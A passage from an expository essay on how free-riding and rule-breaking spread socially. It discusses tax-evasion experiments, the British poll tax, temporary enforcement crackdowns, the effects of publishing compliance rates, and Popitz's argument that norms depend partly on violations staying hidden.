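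Goerg and colleagues then hired people to catalogue library books. Some of them first had to go through newspaper articles and record how much tax celebrities had evaded. These workers were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to steal pens from the desk, but they catalogued about as many books as the others. People had rated stealing at work as more similar to tax evasion than slacking was. The effect is strikingly large for a few articles, and given what happened to the Groningen result, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

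### Whether similar places settle at different levels

Neighbouring towns often differ in how much tax people pay or how much litter they drop, but this alone is poor evidence of social influence. Suppose that 5% of employees and 25% of self-employed people evade a tax, whatever anyone else does. Evasion will then be 7% in a town where 10% of workers are self-employed and 15% in a town where 50% are. People who dislike paying may also move to places that rarely check, which would make neighbours behave alike even if none of them had influenced another.

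A common cause can also make free-riding appear to spread. If a factory closes, many residents may stop paying at once because they are short of money, and the figures will look as though evasion had spread from house to house. Lanfear describes a similar dispute over crime. Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush argued that disorder and crime both arise where residents are unable or unwilling to act together, and found no direct link between the two except for robbery. Their critics replied that crime may have weakened residents' ability to act. Observational data can hardly settle the dispute, because disorder, crime and residents' failure to act together may each cause the others.

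The poll tax is a better test, since councils began with nearly the same level of evasion and then moved far apart. After the tax ended, they drifted back towards one another, as they would if evasion slowly returned to a single stable level. If different levels could sustain themselves, some councils should have stayed at a high level. Besley and colleagues did not test for a tipping point, because they assumed from the start that the feedback was below 1.

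The British data don't rule out a tipping point either. Evasion exceeded 30% in only about one in a hundred council-years and never reached 50%, which is the tipping point in the running example when the cost is 2. Governments rarely let compliance fall so far. The poll tax lasted three years, partly because officials came to regard it as uncollectable.

To establish tipping, researchers would need to show that a place's level of free-riding changed after a temporary shock and stayed changed once the cost, the enforcement and the population had returned to what they were. Ideally, they would also show that similar places recovered from a slightly smaller shock. Few data sets cover enough places for long enough, and in most cases something else changes in the meantime. A sudden collapse is not sufficient evidence, because a multiplier of 3 can turn a moderate shock into a large one without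 a tipping point. The groups in Honduran villages that split into high and low paths are closer to the evidence needed, but they played for only ten rounds.

### Temporary crackdowns

The field evidence only partly supports Kleiman's idea that a temporary increase in enforcement can have lasting results. Suppose a one-year crackdown lowers evasion by 4 points and half of the effect survives each year, roughly as in Britain. Evasion is then 2 points lower the next year, 1 point lower the year after, and so on. These later reductions add up to another 4 points, so counting only the year of the crackdown would miss half of the benefit. But the benefit fades, so the authorities would have to repeat the crackdown to keep evasion down.

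There are several reasons to expect less. The British estimate concerns a loss of compliance, and lost compliance may return faster or slower than a gain would fade. Galbiati and Zanella describe their multiplier as a short-run effect that lasts only while auditing resources stay fixed. A tax agency that always hired enough auditors would have less evasion, but also less amplification to exploit. It can also be hard to tell what worked. Italian tax officials have carried out surprise checks on clusters of businesses, but *The Italian Blitz* notes that media coverage of these checks varied, so higher payments afterwards may be due as much to the coverage as to the checks.

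Crackdowns on minor disorder also rest on the claim that litter and graffiti lead to serious crime, and that claim has held up badly. Lanfear cites critics who argue that such policing falls mostly on poor minorities and damages public trust in the justice system.

The poll tax also suggests that, before introducing a measure many people will think unfair, a government should count the revenue it may lose after repealing the measure. Counting that revenue would have doubled the estimated loss from the poll tax.

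### Publishing violation rates

If people contribute when they think others do, correcting overly pessimistic beliefs should increase contributions. The Zurich students guessed that 57% gave to both funds, but 67% did. On the higher of the experiment's two feedback estimates, correcting this ten-point error would raise giving by about 2.6 points, at almost no cost.

Information may also change the penalties that people expect. In *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment*, researchers told some residents of an urban neighbourhood that their neighbours believed cheating on public goods was rare there. These residents were far more likely than others in the area to expect a neighbour to punish antisocial behaviour. In a second neighbourhood, the same kind of message had no reliable effect.

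One objection to publishing compliance figures is that an accurate figure would lower compliance where people underestimate free-riding. An authority that publishes only good news, however, will eventually lose credibility. Frey and Meier's two figures, 64% and 46%, were both true, which shows how much room an authority has to choose what it publishes. Publicizing individual offenders is also risky if the library workers' reaction to celebrity tax evasion is at all typical. News of high compliance can backfire too, as it did among the trustees in Bicchieri and colleagues' experiment who had most to gain from keeping the money.

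### Norms that survive because violations stay hidden

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz took the argument against publicity furthest. In a 1968 essay, *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the preventive effect of not knowing"), he argued that no system of norms could survive the discovery of every violation, and that sanctions keep their force partly because most offenders escape them. In his view, people break rules far more often than anyone knows. If every violation came to light, the rules would seem less binding, the authorities could not punish everyone, and a punishment that most people had received would no longer carry any disgrace.

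In the model, the penalty depends on the free-riding that people know about. Suppose people in the running example learn of only half of it, so the penalty is 4(1 − n/2). At a cost of 2.2, about 22% would then free-ride, and this state would be stable. With full information there is no cooperative state at that cost, so if a newspaper revealed the other half, free-riding would spread until everyone did it, although nobody's circumstances had changed.

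Popitz's argument is a thought experiment, and the field evidence gives reasons to doubt that exposing violations is usually as dangerous as he suggests. He assumes that people underestimate how common violations are, but the Zurich students overestimated it, and silence would have left their mistake uncorrected. Refusal to pay the poll tax was highly public and backed by an organized campaign, yet most people went back to paying local taxes after the poll tax was abolished. For serious offences such as drunk driving, the Austrians who thought the offence very common were nearly as willing to sanction it as those who thought it rare. Secrecy also protects offenders, including powerful ones, and leaves the authorities without the information they need to stop them. Popitz's warning is most plausible for petty rules that many people quietly break and few feel strongly about, where the penalty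 is already weak and depends heavily on the belief that others comply.
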